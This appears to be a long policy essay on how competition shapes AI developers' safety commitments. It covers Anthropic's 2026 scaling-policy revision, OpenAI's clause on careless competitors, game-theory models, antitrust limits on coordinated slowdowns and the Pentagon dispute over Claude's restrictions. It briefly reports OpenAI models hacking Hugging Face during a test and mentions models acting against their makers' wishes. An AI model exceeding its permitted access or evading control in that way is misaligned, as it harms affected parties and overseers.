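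A framework can also be little more than an announcement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They found many commitments too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had kept its word. The median score was 18 percent, while a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54 percent. If companies were matching each other's best practices, the median would be much closer to 54 percent. They have copied the general form of the framework much more readily than its most demanding parts.

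Filters against biological weapons are a better test, because a company has to build them and run them on its products. Anthropic activated such filters in May 2025 to meet its own policy, and it reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Those companies may have imitated Anthropic, but several developers' models were approaching the same danger threshold that year, so some may have reached the same solution on their own.

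Anthropic's framework now also requires the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same promise, which would make the race to the top a written rule. They also warn that companies that copied Anthropic's original commitments may use its later retreat from some of them as an excuse to weaken their own.

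### Advertising and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests. In May 2025 he accused Amodei of turning legitimate concerns into the most sensational headlines possible (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He did not dismiss the possibility of losing control of AI, but saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm.

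Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei denied that Anthropic engages in "safety theater". He said its safety work makes heavy commercial pressure harder to bear, and admitted that the company sometimes struggles to balance the two. His reply answers the charge only for practices that make it harder for the company to compete. The race to the top depends on companies making their safety practices known, so advertising them is a problem only when recruits and customers cannot tell actual practices from slogans.

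Sacks made a sharper argument in September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for a slower pace of development. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to slow down without waiting for the government. He argued that this was in their own interest, because a serious cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. That summer, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If Sacks is right, slowing down is less of a sacrifice for these companies than it appears, and is weak evidence of how much they care about safety. The market also rewards some kinds of safety work if he is right, which is a large part of what Amodei claims.

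Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company uses influence over the rules or the regulator to protect itself from competition. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

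The economic argument is that an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can easily afford this and startups cannot. A hypothetical $10 million audit would cost about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's expected 2026 sales, but half the sales of a startup that brings in $20 million. The column prefers product liability, since a company's exposure grows with what its products do, and criticises Amodei for leaving liability out of his first essay on pacing.

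Amodei had answered part of this in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53 and had proposed an early version of the revenue limit that exempts smaller companies. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so it would gain nothing by damaging them. In a passage of his second pacing essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that new rules should leave existing liability intact and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

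The exemption answers the concern about small startups well, but it helps a challenger just above the limit less, and a future law might not include it. Sacks fears a system in which every model must wait for approval before release. He calls this a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long waits.

Critics also question who would check the companies' safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR, the kind of evaluator Amodei favours, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the same article, Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture has fewer social ties to Anthropic but depends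 on it for the fee.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's support for regulation whether the company is sincere. In the earlier example, a practice costs a serious company 2 and an unserious one 5. A law requiring the practice would give the serious company an advantage of 3 over its rival. A company could therefore back the law because it wants safer AI or because it wants to burden its competitors.

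### Whether a careful competitor speeds up the race

Amodei admits that the race to the top involves a real tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly for six years and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gives its rivals two things to copy, its safety practices and its speed. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company that is behind can still lead a race to the top, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep some of its influence. Amodei does not estimate how much influence it would lose, which is the important number.

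The models of racing mostly support the critics' view, since adding a competitor usually makes the outcome more dangerous. But they leave out the benefits Amodei has in mind, such as safety techniques that every company can use. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han adds only weak evidence that a fast leader makes others less careful.

Anthropic's defence is that the race would happen without it. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The delay of the first Claude fits this argument, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic waited. The argument is weaker now. If Sacks is even roughly right that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly that sets the frontier, Anthropic partly chooses how fast powerful AI arrives.

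### Whether the standard is high enough

Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a bad one mainly because he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei thinks careful engineering and the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that doing this well, with a moderate amount of caution, will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, companies could all match the best developer's safety standard and still build something they cannot control.

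Competition for recruits would not correct this by itself. Researchers who want to work at a frontier developer have to choose among the existing ones, so a company can attract them by being more careful than its rivals, even if its precautions remove very little of the danger.

Amodei answers that governments should take over where competition stops. In his 2023 summit remarks he called scaling policies a prototype for regulation and hoped that governments would turn the best parts of each into testing and auditing rules. Anthropic counts the laws that now require frameworks, including one in New York, as a success. But in February 2026 it acknowledged that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. It gave the example of protecting against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible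 at present and thinks will probably require help from national security agencies.

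## The view that no company can keep a costly commitment alone

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone, and withdrew its promise to pause. Its explanation is in effect a third view of how competition affects safety commitments. A company may want to be careful, and may even attract recruits that way, but some precautions are so burdensome that a company taking them alone would fall behind. Less careful companies would then build the most capable models, and the world would be no safer. On this view, a company should promise unconditionally only what it can do alone without falling behind, and make its more burdensome promises depend on what its competitors do.

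### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund found no such language in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The list includes security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet that standard itself once its models became capable enough.

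The change affects only future safeguards. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses against chemical and biological weapons.

The old promise had exceptions too. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to act. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, but it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

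### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

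In its February announcement, Anthropic added that the evidence of danger was often too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models come out before such trials finish. A company that stops because of evidence like this will struggle to convince its competitors to stop too.

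Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards by a deadline and that governments could later turn into rules, and he says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were hard but achievable, as with the filters against biological weapons. But its later targets included protecting models from the best-resourced state hackers, which he doubts any company could do within a couple of years without stopping development, possibly for a long time.

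He also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work, staff have a reason to conclude it hasn't. Williams and Freund, who take this problem seriously, see three options for a company in Anthropic's position: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because using the exception would tempt the company to understate how much danger it was adding.

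Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone might sometimes be right, but he objects to promising it in advance. He argues that the decision would depend on the politics of the moment and how convincing the evidence was, and he doubts that anyone can write those conditions down reliably.

### The complaint that staff had called the promise binding

Many people had understood the promise to be firmer than this. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company to pause. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected the first version of something so new to change a lot. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

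The exceptions only partly answer this complaint. They covered the case of a careless competitor, but Anthropic has now withdrawn the promise before any such competitor forced it to. Its board can also rewrite the new policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outsiders therefore have reason to treat the new commitments as statements of Anthropic's current intentions.

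### Anthropic's three commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which what its competitors do, or fail to do, would require it to do more.

| Situation | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
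| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of that kind | Match or exceed their overall level of protection | Yes, until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard works significantly better than Anthropic's and would take comparable or less effort or cost to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

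The two commitments that require delay apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic sets that bar very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress must actually speed up, so a model would not qualify if AI tools were only preventing a slowdown.

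The first two situations leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and a careless competitor are both a few months from a highly capable model. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because a competitor is careless. The third never requires a delay. People who worry about a race to the bottom have this kind of close race in mind, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Karnofsky describes the three commitments as a signal of intentions, and thinks solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

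### OpenAI's clause for careless competitors

OpenAI had planned for careless competitors ten months earlier. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed;
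- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

When a company cannot tell how careful a competitor is, OpenAI's clause is more protective than Anthropic's commitments, even though the clause allows OpenAI to do less and the commitments require Anthropic to do more. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it can lower its requirements, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic can continue in the same situation, because it lacks the strong evidence that would trigger a delay. Such doubt will be common, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

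OpenAI's third condition is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a competitor already sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, attackers can use that one, so a small reduction in OpenAI's safeguards may add little danger. This reasoning does not apply to a model that acts against its makers' wishes, because a badly controlled model at another company does not make one at OpenAI any less dangerous.

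### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when a company can keep a promise to be careful despite competition. Two companies each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers below are one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Competitor is careful | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

A company always does better here by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its competitor is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its competitor races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. If one of them promises to be careful whatever happens, it gets 0 and its competitor gets 4. Anthropic says it wants to avoid this outcome.

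Now suppose racing against a careful competitor earns only 2, perhaps because an accident or a public backlash would hurt the company more than the lead would help it. If the chance that the competitor is careful is *p*, being careful earns 3*p* on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful earns more when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half.

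In this second game, withdrawing a promise can do harm by itself. If a competitor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Anthropic will be careful, it expects a payoff of 1.8 from being careful and 1.6 from racing. If Anthropic's announcement lowers the competitor's estimate to 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from being careful and 1.4 from racing, so it races, even though neither the technology nor the rewards have changed. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same feature at intermediate levels of danger.

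Karnofsky thinks this worry does not fit the current industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. Those companies would still earn 4 by racing against a careful competitor, so they would race no matter how sure they were that Anthropic would be careful.

A conditional promise could lead both companies to be careful even in the first game. If a company could bind itself to copy its competitor, the competitor would get 3 by being careful and 1 by racing, so it would choose to be careful. But the competitor has to believe the promise, even though the company could get 4 by breaking it. Anthropic's change of policy has made such promises harder to believe.

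The company also has to know what its competitor is doing. Suppose its information is correct with probability *q*. A careful competitor then earns 3*q* on average, because it earns nothing when the company mistakenly races. A racing competitor earns *q* + 4(1 − *q*), because it earns 4 when the company is mistakenly careful. The competitor does better by being careful only if *q* is above two-thirds.

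### Three companies with different safeguards

When more than two companies compete, the least careful one can determine what the others have to do. For example, company A might have safeguards at level 5, B at level 3 and C at level 1, where level 4 counts as strong.

Suppose A and B have both adopted OpenAI's clause, and C releases a high-risk model. A and B may then each drop to level 2, the lowest whole level still more protective than C's, if they first satisfy themselves that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If both drop, the average level falls from 3 to about 1.7. The minimum depends on C's level, so if C were at level 0, A and B could drop to 1. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that its promise to keep its existing protections sets a fixed minimum.

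Next, suppose all three companies have adopted Anthropic's second commitment and are close to building highly capable models. A and B both have a competitor at level 1, so neither has to do anything. C has competitors at levels 5 and 3, and since level 3 is not strong, C doesn't have to do anything either. If B rose to level 4, C would have to follow. But the least careful company is probably the least likely to have made such a promise, and as long as C stays at level 1, A and B don't have to act on theirs.

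Anthropic's other commitments would help a little. If A had a clear lead, it would have to show that its model was safe, but only until C started to catch up. B and C would have to try to copy any of A's safeguards that they could adopt at similar cost. Cheap safeguards would therefore tend to spread, but whether companies adopted expensive ones, including delay, would depend on what C did.

### Whether stopping alone is futile

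In Gan's model, a company that stops alone still reduces the danger even though the other labs keep racing, but a rule for all of them would reduce it much more. Anthropic argues that a company would lose safety research and influence by falling behind, and the model does not include this loss.

But a company's place in the field is worth protecting only if the company stays careful. A company that releases models as fast as its least careful competitor, with no better safeguards, has not done so. Anthropic's argument therefore works only to the extent that the company can match its competitors' speed and still take precautions they don't.

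A pause might also persuade others that the danger is real. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible warning and could have led to collective action. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting that a risk is unacceptably high and goes ahead anyway. Karnofsky expects a company that paused in the current political climate to look alarmist, and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a company in the lead is in a better position to propose a joint slowdown than one that has dropped out.

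Events later in 2026 fit parts of both arguments. In September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's merged company) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, so his warning did not simply make Anthropic look deluded. But the warning came from a leading developer, as Karnofsky recommends.

OpenAI has also shown that a leading developer can stop alone for a time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused a major type of training and stopped work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding out what had gone wrong, so the pause is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for years to protect strangers. Anthropic's view is much more convincing for long pauses with no clear end than for delays of a few weeks or months. Anthropic could have kept a promise to make those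 shorter delays.

### Who judges whether competitors are careful

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its three situations applies, and will have to use its best judgment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision too. If it also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the reasoning easier to criticise, but Anthropic still judges its own case, as OpenAI does under its clause.

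Better information about competitors would help both companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models but, as Felstead points out, only on public ones. Unreleased models matter most in a race, and embedded evaluators could see them. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for other developers. He compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. If the same evaluators worked at several developers, they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing how anyone's models work.

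### What antitrust law allows

Companies that can't keep a safety commitment alone might agree with competitors to keep it jointly, but American competition law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

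Felstead applies this law to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause similar work until they have adequate precautions.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
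| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them has a model that fails | Considerable, because courts may see a plain restriction on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when told that anyone's model has failed | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the developers' case |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

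OpenAI's older promise to help a safety-conscious competitor that came close to AGI first could also raise legal problems. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing. But OpenAI also promised to assist the other project. That would presumably require the project's consent, and the result might be an illegal agreement.

Lawyers disagree about how much a safety motive helps competitors defend an agreement under antitrust law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert argued that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition.

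A lot may depend on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but the companies would still be racing each other.

The same law can also stop companies from agreeing to be careless. Clubic cites carmakers that worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to cut emissions further than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that agreed to do no more than the law requires on safety could face a similar case.

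AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. American officials have shown little interest in an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that nobody had asked him for a meeting by mid-September, although OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

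Woodward's department was considering new guidance based on a 2014 statement about sharing information on cyberattacks. Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. Such guidance could make it safer for companies to exchange warnings about dangerous models, but the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they build models. Guidance also covers only how the agencies mean to use their powers, and does not stop customers from suing.

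In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that four subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal pact by publicly supporting Amodei's call to slow down. They object to what they call "collective restraint", not to each company slowing down by itself.

This complicates commitments like Anthropic's. Each company can publish a promise to match careful competitors without signing anything, and Felstead notes that courts have not treated unspoken coordination as a conspiracy. But the more clearly companies respond to each other's promises, the more their conduct resembles the pact that the subscribers allege. A law requiring all of them to slow down would avoid both this problem and the cost of stopping alone. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic,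 by its own logic, should be pushing harder for stronger regulation.

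## How companies set themselves apart on safety, and who rewards them

A race to the top can happen only if recruits, customers, investors or governments reward the more careful developers. These groups also care about other things, such as pay, profit and how good the models are.

### What each developer offers

The six main American developers differ most clearly in who controls them and in what they let the military do with their models.

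| Developer | Who controls it | Terms for classified military work | Published rules and policy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An independent trust elects most directors; seven co-founders control most other votes | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Constitution for its models; supported California's law; signed the EU code |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation | "All lawful purposes", with three stated red lines | Model Spec for its models; signed the EU code |
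| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | "Any lawful use" | Signed the EU code |
| Microsoft | AI is one division of a large listed company | "Any lawful use" | Draft code of conduct for its models; signed the EU code |
| Meta | AI is one division of a large listed company | Not among the companies with agreements in May 2026 | Had not signed the EU code by December 2025 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the power | "Any lawful use" | Musk backed the September 2026 call for a slower pace |

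Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This duty lets directors give up profit for safety, but they decide when to do so.

Anthropic's trust has firmer powers. Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five members with no financial interest in the company, and changed its charter to give them a special class of share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace directors who refuse to dismiss him. On most other questions, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, leaving ordinary shareholders with 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

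This arrangement restrains outside investors more than Anthropic's own people. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October, and Mowshowitz concluded from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It would therefore help most if investors pushed a careful management to hurry, and least if the founders and staff wanted to hurry themselves.

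OpenAI's structure has a different weakness. It rests on OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general, so the company needs their consent to change it. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made OpenAI's own share sale difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general for changes.

Some AI companies publish rules describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Microsoft released a draft code in September 2026. Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with these rules and embarrass the company if the two don't match, but the company can easily rewrite the rules.

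A company's position on legislation is also a statement, and it doesn't bind the company. If the bill passes, the law applies to the company and its competitors alike. Some developers used to set themselves apart by reporting on risks, but California now requires all large developers to publish a safety framework.

A restriction in a customer's contract is more costly, because the company may lose the customer. Anthropic had two such restrictions in its work for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

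### The dispute over military use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of Anthropic's work with the Department of Defense. The department granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or stop a prohibited use, so both prohibitions depended on the department's compliance.

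In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

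Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026 that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

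Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then went much further, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

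### What OpenAI and the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also says it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

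The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the restrictions OpenAI published mostly follow the law. For example, the ban on directing autonomous weapons covers cases where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who pointed out that the department could change its policies later. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the department's directive on testing autonomous weapons but not for the policies that require human control.

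OpenAI's practical controls look stronger than its wording. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, so it cannot install them in a drone that must work offline. OpenAI also runs its own filters, and its staff with security clearances help oversee the work. Anthropic had handed over its models and could not monitor or change them. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, the company has promised less than Anthropic but can check more of how its models are used. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called its claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

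On March 2, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

By May 1 the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, the startup Reflection and, a few hours after the others, Oracle (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department said the companies it announced that day had accepted "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had once supplied the only AI model on those networks.

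### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the government had used two different laws against it.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures but left the department free to choose another supplier (Lin, 2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the law on supply chain risks gave Hegseth no power to stop military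 contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, her ruling covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains that the case in Washington concerned a separate designation under a law on federal purchasing. In April, the appeals court there refused to suspend it, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of technology during a war. On September 25 the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought these irrelevant. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions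 into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented when a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

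For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. After the Washington ruling, any developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks has to worry that the military will treat the training itself as a threat. OpenAI also controls its own filters, and the majority's reasoning could in principle apply to them. The department accepted those filters from OpenAI, which had agreed to let it use the models for all lawful purposes.

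### What the dispute cost each company

Losing the military contract itself cost Anthropic little, because it would have supplied at most about 0.2 percent of the company's expected sales in 2026. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked about the risk of dealing with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

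A court granted the injunction within a month, so most of this loss never happened. But a company deciding whether to follow Anthropic's example should probably treat the risk as closer to the full loss, since no one could have known in February how the courts would rule.

Within weeks of the ban, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its best model, Mythos, which finds weaknesses in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Officials evidently wanted the model badly enough to overlook the quarrel, but they gave Anthropic no credit for its restrictions. The department gave its classified work to the competitors that accepted its terms.

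### What the public and business customers did

Consumers reacted within a day. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28 as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday.

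Claude was already rising in popularity, having entered the American top ten for the first time on February 13, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign that played on OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac. ChatGPT also had about 900 million weekly users, so even after a fourfold jump, one day's uninstalls could be a very small share of them.

The reaction may still have influenced OpenAI, which added its clause on surveillance after a weekend of uninstalls and criticism. OpenAI said it added the clause for clarity, and outsiders can't tell how much the lost users mattered. But the episode fits Amodei's account of the race to the top quite well, because people switched companies and cited a practice as their reason, and the company they had left then moved a little towards that practice.

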